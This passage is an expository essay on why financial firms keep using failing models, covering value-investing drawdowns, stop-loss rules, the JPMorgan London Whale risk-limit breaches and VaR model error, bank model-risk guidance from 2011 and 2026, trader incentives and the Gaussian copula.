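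But Asness gave a reason others could check. Cheap shares had become much cheaper relative to expensive ones, and by his measures the gap was close to or beyond its previous record. A value strategy can lose money because this gap widens or because the cheap companies' businesses do worse than expected. A wider gap leaves more to gain if prices return to normal, as with the share that fell to $80, while worse business results suggest the shares deserved to be cheap. In May 2020 Asness showed that the gap was still very wide when he left out technology companies or the largest companies, or used other measures of value.

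Robert Arnott, Campbell Harvey, Vitali Kalesnik and Juhani Linnainmaa separately reached similar conclusions. They estimated in 2020 that value shares had lost about 55% relative to expensive ones since 2007, and attributed much of this to the widening gap in valuations. Arnott's firm also sold value strategies, so he had a commercial interest.

Baruch Lev and Anup Srivastava made a serious case on the other side in 2019, arguing that value strategies had become less reliable because accounting rules treat most spending on research and brands as an expense instead of an asset. A software company can look expensive merely because its most valuable assets are missing from the accounts. The gap had also been wide before it widened further, so its size was little help in predicting when the losses would end.

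Given this evidence, a newcomer in 2020 could reasonably have started a value strategy or stayed away. AJO Partners, a Philadelphia firm that managed about $10 billion with similar methods, announced in October 2020 that it would close, and blamed the long underperformance of value stocks. Value stocks rebounded strongly the next month, after good news about a Covid vaccine. AQR's oldest hedge fund strategy gained 43.5% in 2022, its best year.

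The recovery counts against the claim that value had stopped working for good, and it would be expected if Asness's explanation were right. But neither firm could have known that the vaccine news was coming, so the recovery doesn't prove that AQR was right to stay or that AJO was wrong to close. AQR also kept revising its models, so the later gains are not a clean test of the models that lost money. People are also more likely to retell the story of a manager who held on and recovered than of one who held on and went out of business. A fund with much higher leverage could have made the same judgement about value and failed before value recovered.

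AQR's public explanations are evidence against escalation, but they can't rule it out. A document from before 2018 listing the results that would make the firm abandon value investing would be better evidence.

### Letting someone else decide, and deciding in advance

If people favour models they chose themselves, a firm can let someone else decide whether to keep those models. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested separating the two decisions in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. The California banks' behaviour after managers left is also consistent with this approach.

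The replacement has to be independent in judgement as well as in name. Brian Gunia, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky found in *Vicarious entrapment* (2009) that people also escalated someone else's failing decision if they felt connected to that person. If the explanation based on preferences is right, a successor hired for believing in value investing will be about as reluctant to give it up as the founder. A sceptic from another team would be more independent, but might understand the strategy less well and close it after an ordinary bad year.

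A firm can also write down stopping criteria before it starts a model. In an experiment published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw found that setting a minimum target in advance was one of the remedies that reduced commitment to a losing product. But advance limits can also make people stop too early. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people who had set a budget for a project often refused to exceed it even when further spending would have paid off.

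The last mistake can also influence the next decision. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one had different effects on later escalation. A trading firm that closed a model a month before it recovered may judge the next losing model by that experience. Criteria agreed in advance make this less likely, as long as the firm doesn't rewrite them during the loss.

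The best criteria for stopping a model are based on the reason it is supposed to work. A value manager could decide in advance to review the strategy after a 15% loss, continue if the gap between cheap and expensive shares had widened enough to explain the loss, and stop if the gap had stayed the same. Under this rule, the manager could have continued through most of 2020 without improvising a justification. The firm would still need a maximum loss at which it stops regardless of the cause, because it could run out of money before the gap narrowed.

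### When stop-loss rules help

A stop-loss rule automatically reduces or closes a position once losses reach a set level. This leaves the manager no room to argue for keeping the position, but the rule applies even if the strategy is still sound. In "When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?" (2014), Kathryn Kaminski and Andrew Lo show that whether such a rule improves returns depends on whether losses tend to be followed by more losses.

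A simplified version shows why. Suppose a strategy earns π a month above the risk-free rate on average, with a standard deviation of σ, and a fraction ρ of any month's deviation from the average carries over to the next month. After a month one standard deviation below average, the expected return for the following month is π − ρσ. Sitting that month out raises the expected return only if this is negative, so:

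ρ > π / σ

The right-hand side is the monthly Sharpe ratio, which is about 0.29 for a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. After a month one standard deviation below average, stopping such a strategy pays only if at least 29% of the shortfall carries over into the next month. After a month two standard deviations below average, about 14% is enough. If returns are independent from month to month, ρ is zero and stopping gives up the average return. If losses tend to reverse, as value investors expect, stopping costs even more.

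Kaminski and Lo also tested stop-loss rules on stock index futures, contracts that track a whole market. Over longer periods, some rules raised returns while substantially reducing volatility. That result may not carry over from holding an index to a strategy that buys what has fallen. If one more loss would ruin a firm, it may still want a stop-loss that lowers its expected return, just as people buy insurance.

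Multi-strategy hedge funds rely heavily on such rules. They divide their money among many independent teams, known as pods, and a central office controls how much each team gets. According to a Hindustan Times article from November 2026, many of these funds make a team start unwinding its positions after it loses more than 5%, and may close the team if it loses more than 7.5%. The arrangement also takes the decision away from the team that chose the trades and gives it to a central office that is less attached to them.

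These limits are harsher on teams that take more risk, and at high volatility they close good teams almost as quickly as bad ones. Suppose a team's returns follow a random walk and, for simplicity, it doesn't reduce its positions at 5%. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 5% a year, it takes eight years on average to fall below its peak by 7.5% of its starting capital, compared with a little over two years for a team with no skill. At 10% volatility, the average is one year for the skilled team and about seven months for the unskilled one.

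Technology shares fell in October 2026 as enthusiasm for AI weakened, and the Hindustan Times reports that the moves were more than enough to force liquidations under these rules. One objection to such rules is that they make teams sell when prices are low. Suppose a team with $1 billion of shares loses 5% and sells half of what remains. If the shares then return to their old price, the team recovers only $25 million of its $50 million loss. If the shares instead fall another 5%, the sale saves the team about $24 million.

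The events of that autumn don't show that selling was a mistake. Technology shares plunged again on 5 November, when managers had little left to sell, so those who had cut their positions in October avoided part of the fall. A few weeks is also too short a time to judge a rule that a fund applies for years.

A better criticism is that, under the limits, a shared loss counts as evidence about each team. The teams are supposed to make unrelated trades, but in June about 47% of hedge funds' holdings were exposed to AI. Suppose a team loses 8%, of which 7 points come from a fall in technology shares that also hit most of the other teams. The loss is still real, so reducing the team's positions may be prudent, especially as many funds might soon be selling the same shares. But the team's own choices account for only one point of the loss, which is a poor reason to close the team.

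## Risk limits that give way as the position grows

A stop-loss rule, like any other risk limit, protects a firm only if the firm obeys it. In early 2012 a portfolio at JPMorgan, the largest US bank, tripled while exceeding one limit after another, and it eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. Managers received reports of the breaches as they happened, but for months they mostly changed the limits or disputed the measurements.

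### How value at risk works

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will not exceed over a set period with a set probability, such as 95%. If daily returns follow a normal distribution and average roughly zero, the one-day 95% VaR is:

VaR = 1.645 × σ × V

Here V is the value of the position, σ is the standard deviation of its daily returns, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that separates the worst 5% of days from the rest. A $100 million position with a daily standard deviation of 1% has a VaR of $1.645 million. Its owner should expect to lose more than this on about one day in 20, or 12 to 13 trading days a year, but VaR does not measure how much more.

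Large banks often apply past market moves to their present positions instead of assuming a normal distribution. JPMorgan calculated what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the previous 264 trading days, then averaged the 33 worst results, or 12.5% of the total. If the results were normally distributed, that average would lie about 1.65 standard deviations below the mean, which is very close to a 95% VaR. Because the method uses only past moves, a quiet year produces a low figure even if the next year is volatile.

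With either method, VaR is proportional to the size of the position and to the estimate of how much prices move. A firm can therefore reduce its VaR by selling or by lowering the estimate.

### Four ways to answer a breach

Suppose the owner of the $100 million position has exceeded its VaR limit of $1.5 million by about 10%. It can sell $9 million of the position, grant a two-week exception, or raise the limit to $1.7 million. It can also adopt a new risk model that estimates the standard deviation at 0.9%, which lowers the VaR to $1.48 million without selling any of the position.

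When a position exceeds its risk limit, a firm can be right to grant an exception, raise the limit or change the risk model instead of selling. An exception makes sense if an offsetting trade will go through tomorrow, and a limit may be out of date if the firm's capital has doubled. The old model may also overstate the risk, so a firm that always sold would sometimes take a loss because of a bad measurement.

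But selling becomes less attractive as the position grows. If the position and the limit are both a hundred times larger, the firm has to sell about $880 million. If that pushes the price down by 1%, the firm loses roughly $91 million on the part it keeps. At either size, granting an exception or raising the limit takes an e-mail, and a new model takes a few months of an analyst's time. The potential loss from keeping the position is also a hundred times larger, but it might never happen, while the loss from selling is immediate and appears under the manager's name.

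### A hedge without a target

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for other business. In 2006 the CIO approved trading in credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The buyer of protection pays the seller a regular premium, and the seller pays the buyer if a company defaults. The CIO mainly traded indices that each cover many companies.

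A team in London ran these trades as the Synthetic Credit Portfolio. Bruno Iksil was the head trader, Javier Martin-Artajo supervised him, and Achilles Macris ran the London office. They worked for Ina Drew, the bank's chief investment officer.

The bank described the portfolio as a hedge. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, testified that it was meant to make a little money in good times and much more in a crisis, when the bank would be losing money elsewhere. But in more than five years the CIO produced no document that specified which losses the portfolio should offset, so nobody could show that the hedge had become too big. Drew called its size a "guesstimate". Some managers thought it protected the whole bank, others thought it protected only the CIO's own investments, and Macris thought it protected only the international part of those investments. Patrick Hagan, the CIO's senior quantitative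 analyst, spent about three-quarters of his time on the portfolio, but he told the Subcommittee that the bank never informed him what positions it held elsewhere.

The portfolio's net notional value, roughly the amount of debt it insured after subtracting offsetting trades, rose from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. Late that year one bet earned about $400 million. In December the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky holdings more heavily and determines how much capital regulators require. The usual way is to sell risky holdings, but the traders also wanted to keep the profits they would make if companies defaulted, and from January they wanted to stop the losses that came as credit markets improved.

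They tried to do all of this by trading more. In early January they bought more protection, then sold far more than they had bought. The premiums from these sales offset some of the losses, and the sales were supposed to balance the protection the CIO already held. But the protection it sold covered different companies and periods from the protection it held. A bank that has bought protection on weak companies and sold it on strong ones can lose on both if the weak companies recover while the strong ones deteriorate. By the end of March the portfolio had reached $157 billion, including $40 billion of protection sold that month. The bank's supervisor later described the March sales as doubling down. The CIO had become a net seller of protection, so it stood to lose in the kind of crisis the portfolio was meant to guard against.

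### Two weeks in January

The CIO's VaR limit was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the CIO exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit as well. The bank stayed over its limit for four days. Written policy required a unit in breach to reduce its position immediately unless the people who had set the limit granted an exception. Dimon told the Subcommittee that in practice a breach was supposed to start a conversation.

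Dimon and the rest of the bank's operating committee received notices of the breach. On 20 January Irvin Goldman, the CIO's new chief risk officer, wrote to John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer. Goldman described a new VaR model as the most important remedy and expected it to lower the credit portfolio's VaR by 44%. Three days later, risk staff asked Dimon and Hogan to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time the new model should be ready. Each replied, "I approve." Drew raised the CIO's own limit to $105 million, and the CIO exceeded that too within days.

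The bank approved the model on 30 January and applied it to the figures for 27 January. The CIO's VaR for that day fell from $132 million to $66 million. The Subcommittee found that the bank took no significant action to reduce the VaR other than changing the model.

Someone had recommended lowering the CIO's limit to $70 million at the same time, but the bank left it at $95 million. Because the new model gave half the old figure, this had the same effect as raising the old limit to about $190 million. Even a $70 million limit would have allowed as much risk as $140 million had under the old model. The traders used the extra allowance, and on 6 April the new model put the CIO's VaR at $68 million, well within the limit, while the old model would have shown $192 million.

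### The error in the new model

Hagan built the new model at Martin-Artajo's request. He worked with the traders, had never designed a VaR model before, and said he felt rushed. He also ran it himself, typing data into spreadsheets every day, often for hours, because he never received the money for a proper database.

JPMorgan's own task force reported on the losses in January 2013 and found a mistake in one of the spreadsheets' formulas. The spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Suppose the rate rose from 2.0 to 2.2:

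Intended: (2.2 − 2.0) / 2.1 = 9.5%

Actual: (2.2 − 2.0) / 4.2 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every change. If a portfolio's value depended only on this rate, the mistake alone would have halved its VaR. The value of the CIO's portfolio also depended on other factors, and the model had other faults, including an unapproved component. The task force concluded that the mistake had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but that finding does not show how much of the drop to $66 million the mistake caused.

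Hagan said the new model generally gave results about 20% lower than the old one did, and he was very surprised when investigators told him of the 50% drop. A 20% reduction would have put the CIO's VaR at about $106 million on 27 January, still above its permanent limit.

### Why the traders wanted a new model

There is no good evidence that Hagan made the mistake on purpose, but the wish for a lower figure is much better documented. On 22 December 2011 Martin-Artajo sent Drew a plan to reduce risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, of which $7 billion would come from changing models. The VaR model accounted for only $0.5 billion of that. In January, after the limit breach, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to keep up the pressure on the staff reviewing the new VaR model.

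The portfolio's size was part of the reason. A presentation that Iksil gave Drew in January estimated that shrinking the portfolio could cost $590 million if the bank kept its standard capital model, but as little as $100 million if it accepted the CIO's version. On 1 March Macris wrote that if the CIO had to reduce the portfolio, "we will not be able to defend our positions", and his solution was to win the argument about methodology.

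The traders also had a reasonable statistical case against the old model. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on about 12 trading days a year, but Hagan said they had not exceeded the bank's figure once in the previous year. If each day had an independent 5% chance of a loss above that figure, the chance of 250 days without one would be about 3 in a million. Trading days aren't independent, and a calm year could explain part of the result. Still, the old model probably overstated the risk, though not necessarily by a factor of two.

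An error that lowers a risk figure is hard to catch when people want a lower figure, because they can sincerely believe it is more accurate. If the formula had doubled every change, the CIO would have been much further over its limit, and the traders would probably have checked the spreadsheet that day. The actual mistake ended the breach, and it remained in place until the losses became public. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months and investigated the differences, but this time it did only limited testing.

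### What happened to the other limits

The portfolio exceeded all five kinds of risk limit the CIO had. There were more than 330 breaches from January to April 2012.

| Limit on | First breach in 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value if every credit premium rises by 0.01 percentage points | 6 January | Risk staff proposed a higher limit, then planned a replacement; the breach continued until May |
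| Value at risk | 16 January | Temporary higher limit, then a new model |
| Change in value if every premium rises by a tenth | 22 March | Drew stopped trading the next day but kept the positions |
| Actual losses over five days | 26 March | No serious attempt to investigate or end it |
| Loss in an imagined crisis, such as an oil shock | 29 March | Breach continued through April |

The CIO's risk staff fairly objected that the limit in the first row assumed all premiums moved by the same amount, when premiums for weak companies usually move more than those for strong ones. But JPMorgan's investment bank already used a version of the limit that corrected for this, and the CIO produced one in April, when senior managers were preparing to answer questions about the portfolio. By 17 April the portfolio had exceeded the uncorrected limit for 71 days and stood 1,074% above it.

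The limit on actual losses was lenient because of how the bank added them up. The limit was $70 million over one day, five days or 20 days. The bank left any day that had already broken the one-day limit out of the five-day total, to avoid penalising a unit twice. A unit that lost $15 million on each of four days and $80 million on the fifth would have lost $140 million, twice the limit, but the five-day report would show $60 million.

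The bank also estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year. This figure rose from about $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion on 22 February. Peter Weiland, the CIO's senior market risk officer, told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage", later explaining that he meant unreliable. C. S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model group, replied that most of the increase came from $33 billion of new positions. Martin-Artajo disputed the $33 billion figure.

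The estimate was close to the final loss, but partly by coincidence, since it described an extreme year and the portfolio grew further in March. The more useful warning was that the estimate had tripled in seven weeks. Hagan responded by proposing that the bank split the trades between two risk calculations in whatever way required the least capital. A colleague advised him not to put such things in e-mails, but the bank then let him choose the initial split.

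The breach on 22 March is the best evidence that a limit could still work. Drew considered that measure the most important one, and she halted trading within a day. But she did not order sales, and by then the portfolio was too big to sell quickly. Its largest position equalled 10 to 15 days of all trading in that index. A cap on individual positions, like the investment bank's, would have stopped the CIO from building one this large, but the CIO had none.

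### Hidden losses and the managers' account

A credit derivative often has no single market price, so the CIO had to value its positions within the range that dealers quoted. If dealers would buy a contract for $98 and sell it for $102, the CIO would normally have valued it near $100. From late January, it increasingly chose prices nearer the favourable end of the range. Iksil told the junior trader Julien Grout that this practice was "getting idiotic". For five days in March, Grout kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the CIO's valuations and the middle prices. On 16 March it showed reported losses of $161 million for the year, compared with $593 million at the middle prices.

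In May the bank's controller broadly accepted the valuations as consistent with industry practice. The bank changed its mind after listening to recordings of the traders' phone calls, and in July it added $660 million to the first-quarter losses. US prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Grout in 2013 with hiding losses, which both denied. The prosecutors dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer thought they could rely on Iksil's testimony.

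The loss at the end of March was first reported as $719 million. It grew to $2 billion in May, $4.4 billion at the end of June and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Drew described her oversight as reasonable and diligent, and said that members of the London team had understated the losses and kept the portfolio's true risks from her. She had earlier told the Subcommittee that she first learned of Grout's spreadsheet in July 2012, after leaving the bank. Asked why nobody had lowered the VaR limit when the model changed, she said "everything can't happen at once". She conceded that the rising VaR should have made managers stop and think.

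Dimon said he could approve a higher limit in seconds because he relied on his risk staff. The bank denied that it had changed the model to let the traders take more risk, though Dimon acknowledged to Congress that the change had that effect. The four London staff declined interviews with the Senate investigators, so the 2013 account relies on their e-mails and recorded calls. Iksil wrote in 2016 that senior managers had initiated and approved the strategy and that he had carried out their instructions.

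Drew's account is plausible for March, when the reported losses were several hundred million dollars too low. It does not explain January, when the VaR notices she and Dimon received correctly reported the breach, which began before the traders had moved far from the middle prices. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accused the CIO of pushing the model through to take more risk. The e-mails support this accusation against the traders, but they show only that Dimon and Hogan accepted a convenient explanation without asking for evidence. The traders' pay may also have mattered, but the rush to approve the model is understandable without it.

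### Which part of effective challenge failed

Bank supervisors call the remedy for such failures "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes in a model. These experts need independence and enough standing in the organisation.

JPMorgan had people with the necessary expertise. Its model reviewers noticed that Hagan's spreadsheets were prone to error and asked for an automated system. Venkatakrishnan's group correctly linked the rising loss estimate to the growing position. There was less expertise inside the CIO, where Goldman was in his first risk management job at the bank. The reviewers also missed the faulty formula, although comparing the two models' results over a few weeks would have given them a strong reason to look for one.

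The CIO's greatest weakness was that its risk controls were not independent of the people they were meant to check. Hagan developed and operated the model for the people whose risk it measured. Since 2009 Weiland had reported to the bank's chief risk officer instead of directly to Drew, but when investigators asked whether this had made any difference, he said, "Not really." Goldman had been a portfolio manager under Drew and still reported partly to her. In February a risk officer sent Iksil a draft request for a higher limit and asked whether he agreed with it, although Iksil's trades had caused the breach.

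Model review and risk management also failed to restrain the CIO. The model reviewers could have refused approval, but they approved the model on condition that the CIO fix its problems, set no deadline, and never checked whether it had. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO had sped up the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. Weiland did not believe it was his job to enforce limits. The post of CIO chief risk officer was empty throughout 2011, and several managers wrongly thought that Weiland held it.

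Even all three conditions together may not be enough, because somebody also has to read the reports. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), JPMorgan's main supervisor, had about 65 staff based at the bank, and it had independence and legal power. The bank sent it routine reports of the January breaches and notices about the new model. There is no evidence that the OCC asked any questions about them before newspapers wrote about the trades in April.

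### Do stronger risk departments reduce risk?

In "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk" (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether large US bank holding companies with stronger risk departments had lower risk. They used public filings to build an index of each department's strength. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if its board's risk committee was experienced and met often. They measured risk mainly by how far a bank's share price fell on its worst days of the year.

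Banks with higher scores before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had smaller extreme falls and fewer bad loans during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower extreme risk the next year.

This is consistent with independence and standing reducing risk, but a cautious board might choose both a powerful risk officer and safer investments. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that losses led a bank to strengthen its risk department, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. The index also describes a whole bank, not its individual units. In 2011 JPMorgan had a bankwide chief risk officer and a risk committee on its board, but the CIO had no chief risk officer of its own. Drew, Goldman and Hogan all attended the committee's meeting on 20 March 2012, but nobody told the committee about the losses or the breaches. An outsider could have learned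 from the bank's filings that the committee existed and met, but not that its members hadn't been told.

### The US guidance of April 2026

US supervisors had recommended effective challenge in guidance issued in April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan approved the CIO's model. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The agencies still recommend that banks subject models to effective challenge, test them before first use, monitor them afterwards, and keep a list of those they use. They also ask banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. They expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

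The new text states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound" practices. In November 2012, the OCC called JPMorgan's management of its VaR models an unsafe and unsound practice. Supervisors could presumably make the same finding today, but the OCC made it months after the losses. A supervisor who noticed only that a bank had skipped its usual comparison of old and new models would now have weaker grounds for criticising the bank, unless the omission was itself unsafe.

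In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to banks, the agencies cite advances in technology, industry feedback and their own supervisory experience as reasons for the change. They add that a practice that suits one bank may not suit another. The argument is reasonable, because effort spent on documenting a trivial model is not available for an important one, and the stricter expectations of 2011 did not prevent JPMorgan's failure. Under the new text, the quality of validation also depends on its rigour, regardless of how the bank is organised. Weiland's case supports this approach, since his new reporting line changed nothing.

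The strongest objection is that discretion helps whoever is in a hurry. The guidance accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is finished, provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and adds suitable controls. The CIO could easily have claimed such a need in January 2012, and the bank would again have judged for itself whether the added controls were strict enough. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. A VaR model is covered even if it runs in a spreadsheet, but a bank might treat a sheet that only prepares the model's inputs as simple arithmetic, and a single wrong division there can distort the result.

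For models that have no useful theory behind them, the guidance accepts other evidence that the design is sound, such as interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models. This makes it easier for a bank to approve machine learning models. Benchmarking is more useful than interpretability measures, which give no economic reason for a model's results. At JPMorgan, someone could have done it without any insight into credit markets, by asking why the results of two models of the same portfolio differed by half.

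The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and act with some autonomy) because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Detailed advice on them might well be obsolete within a year. But the exclusion leaves banks with no common standard for the systems whose behaviour they are least able to predict, beyond a general statement that each bank's own risk management should determine the controls. According to the OCC, the agencies planned to ask for public comment "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The guidance also does not cover hedge funds such as Two Sigma, because it is addressed only to banks.

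The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority took a firmer approach in its model risk principles, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Like the US text, they are expectations and not detailed rules, but the regulator asks each bank to assess itself against them at least once a year and to plan how it will correct any shortfall. They cover AI models, with no separate exemption for generative systems. Banks are also expected to consider the same controls for complex rule-based software that affects important decisions, even when it doesn't meet the definition of a model. A named senior manager has to take responsibility for the whole framework. The UK approach costs more and may slow the adoption of useful models, and there is not yet good evidence that it prevents losses. But it would make it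 harder for a bank to leave its managers unsure who is in charge of risk, as JPMorgan's were in 2011.

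## Incentives: pay, competition and models built into the business

Independent reviewers can correct managers who misjudge a model, but their task is harder when the managers see the danger and still gain by carrying on. Complacency, outcome bias and escalation of commitment all involve some error of judgement, but incentives can keep a bad model running without one. Stopping the model may leave the person who decides worse off than continuing would, even though the firm would benefit. US prosecutors allege that the Two Sigma modeller tampered with models to increase his pay.

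### A trader who is down $50 million

Suppose a trader is responsible for a book of positions that has lost $50 million this year. If the trader closes it now, the loss stays at $50 million. If the model runs until December, there is a 30% chance that the book ends the year $20 million up and a 70% chance that it loses another $100 million. The trader receives 10% of any final profit and pays nothing towards a loss.

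| $ million | Stop now | Continue and recover (30%) | Continue and lose (70%) | Average if continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, before the bonus | −50 | +20 | −150 | −99 |
| Trader | 0 | +2 | 0 | +0.6 |

Continuing costs the firm $49 million on average and earns the trader $0.6 million. The firm should continue only if the chance of recovery is above 59%, while the trader gains from any chance above zero. Paying the trader $1 million to stop would be far cheaper for the firm, but few firms would want to reward a trader for losing $50 million.

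The same contract can make a trader cautious after a good year. If the book were $50 million up and faced the same gamble, the trader could stop and collect a $5 million bonus, while continuing would lower the average bonus to $3.6 million. The conflict with the firm is therefore worst when a model is already losing money, which is also when the firm most needs the trader's honest opinion.

The example leaves out the trader's career. A trader who would keep the job after losing $50 million but not after losing $150 million has a good reason to stop. If the firm would fire the trader for losing $50 million, recovering the loss is the only way to keep the job.

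### Investors who leave after a loss

Hedge fund managers typically earn a percentage of the money they manage as well as a share of the profits, so they lose income when investors leave. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed the consequences in "The Limits of Arbitrage" (1997). Investors often can't tell whether a fund lost money through bad luck or bad judgement, so they judge it by its returns. Suppose a fund has put all its $500 million into bonds that its model considers cheap, and the bonds fall by 10%. The fund loses $50 million, and investors withdraw another $50 million. The manager then has to sell bonds just when, if the model is right, they offer the best return. Managers who foresee this may avoid such trades or keep cash in reserve.

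Here the incentive is to stop, which can end a sound model too early. But investors also leave managers who stay out of a strategy that is making money for others. Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, largely avoided technology shares in the late 1990s. Losses and withdrawals shrank it from more than $20 billion in 1998 to about $6 billion, and Robertson announced its closure in March 2000, the month the technology boom peaked. A manager who expects a crash but can't say when may keep running a popular model to avoid losing investors as Robertson did.

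Evidence on whether fund managers take more risk when they fall behind is mixed. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported in 1996, using monthly returns, that US mutual funds with poor results at mid-year raised their volatility more in the second half than funds that were ahead. Jeffrey Busse repeated the test with daily returns in 2001 and did not find the effect.

### Rivals who keep the profits

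Competition between firms creates a similar problem for chief executives. Suppose two banks each earn $100 million a year from a product whose model understates the risk. Each year there is a 10% chance of a crisis that would cost each bank $2 billion, an average of $200 million a year, so both should stop selling the product. But there is a 73% chance of three years without a crisis. A bank that stopped alone would have reported $300 million less profit than its rival by then, and its shareholders might have replaced the chief executive. If the crisis comes while both banks are still selling the product, both fail, and each chief executive can defend the decision by saying that nobody predicted the crisis.

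Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in July 2007 that his bank had to keep dancing as long as the music played, referring to loans for company takeovers. He resigned that November after heavy losses on mortgage securities. His remark shows that he felt pressure to keep up with rivals, but not that he expected the losses.

### A formula for loans that default together

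A firm can also find it hard to drop a model that its rivals, auditors and trading partners all use. The best-documented example is the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used before the 2008 crisis to price pools of loans.

The value of a pool of loans depends heavily on whether the loans tend to default together. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace part of the method for modelling this to life insurance. People are more likely to die after losing a spouse. To reflect this in the price of pensions that continue until both spouses have died, researchers used a copula, which combines each spouse's separate chances of dying by a given age into a joint probability. Allowing for the connection reduced the value of such a pension by about 5%. David Li, a statistician with actuarial training, applied the idea to companies, replacing death with default.

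In a common version of the formula, each borrower's condition is:

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which affects all the borrowers, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers. A borrower with a 2% chance of defaulting does so when X falls below −2.05. When ρ is close to 0, defaults are scattered because each depends mostly on the borrower's own luck, but when it is close to 1, nearly all the borrowers survive or default together.

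On average 2% of the loans default, whatever the correlation. But in a very large pool, the chance that more than 30% default is practically zero at a correlation of 0.01, about 1 in 600 at 0.3 and about 1 in 45 at 0.99. Banks sold such pools as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), divided into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and pays the most interest. A tranche that loses money only after 30% of the pool has defaulted looks very safe at a correlation of 0.3 and much less safe at 0.99.

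Correlations between borrowers are hard to estimate from data. Once a market in standard tranches existed, traders could run the formula backwards from a tranche's price to find the correlation that matched it.

### Why sceptics kept using it

MacKenzie and Spears drew on interviews with 114 people in this market, including 29 quants, the specialists who build and use such models. They interviewed eight of the quants before the crisis began in summer 2007, so any doubts these quants expressed were not claimed in hindsight. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the formula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth, a junior quant who mostly defended it, admitted that it underestimated extreme events. One complaint was that a pool should have a single correlation, yet matching market prices required a different one for each tranche. Five people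 are a small sample, and a market upset in 2005 may have influenced them, but the interviews show that some of the formula's most expert users did not believe in it.

Until about 2005, banks had no good alternative to the copula. Better models then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched, and it was a fairly small participant in this market. Their companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), explains why the others kept the copula.

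The copula stayed in use partly because it helped traders communicate. A hedge fund manager described ending a day's negotiation by agreeing on a correlation of 12%, so that both sides could adjust the price fairly if the market moved overnight. This would not have worked if they had used very different models. But different banks' versions of the copula gave slightly different prices for the same correlation, and by 2006 traders were giving up quoting correlations for the standard products, so communication alone would probably not have kept the copula in use.

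Traders' pay was a stronger reason. Suppose a bank charges $100 million for a ten-year deal that its model values at $95 million. If the bank can book the $5 million as profit on the first day, a trader who gets 10% of the profit earns $500,000 that year. If it has to spread the profit over ten years, the trader earns $50,000 a year and will almost certainly leave before the end. After the collapse in 2001 of the energy company Enron, which had booked such profits freely, auditors demanded observable inputs and evidence that the deal was hedged. They accepted correlations calculated from market prices with the standard formula. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that without first-day profits a bank's traders would all leave for competitors.

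Hedging also tied traders to the formula, because risk controllers used it to judge whether a trader's positions offset one another. A quant with a better model would have wanted different hedges, which the controllers would have considered wrong. A position based on that model could also have lost money for years while everyone else priced by the old formula. JPMorgan's own quants had devised the standard version, but the bank adopted it internally only about a year later, because everyone else was using it.

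Evidence may persuade staff who believe in a bad model to abandon it, but these quants already had evidence of their model's faults and could not change what auditors, controllers and rival traders used. The formula was also useful to them, since a model that everyone uses can predict tomorrow's prices well even if it is wrong about defaults. Their banks could still explain the model, but they could not stop using it without giving up much of the business.

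MacKenzie and Spears warn against treating this as pure self-interest, because even a selfish trader needs some shared method to work out what is profitable. They also reject Salmon's (2009) popular claim, in *Recipe for Disaster*, that the formula itself brought down the financial system. The trading desks they studied lost around a billion dollars, which a large bank can survive. Much larger losses, including $34 billion at Citigroup and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch, came from CDOs built from mortgage securities.

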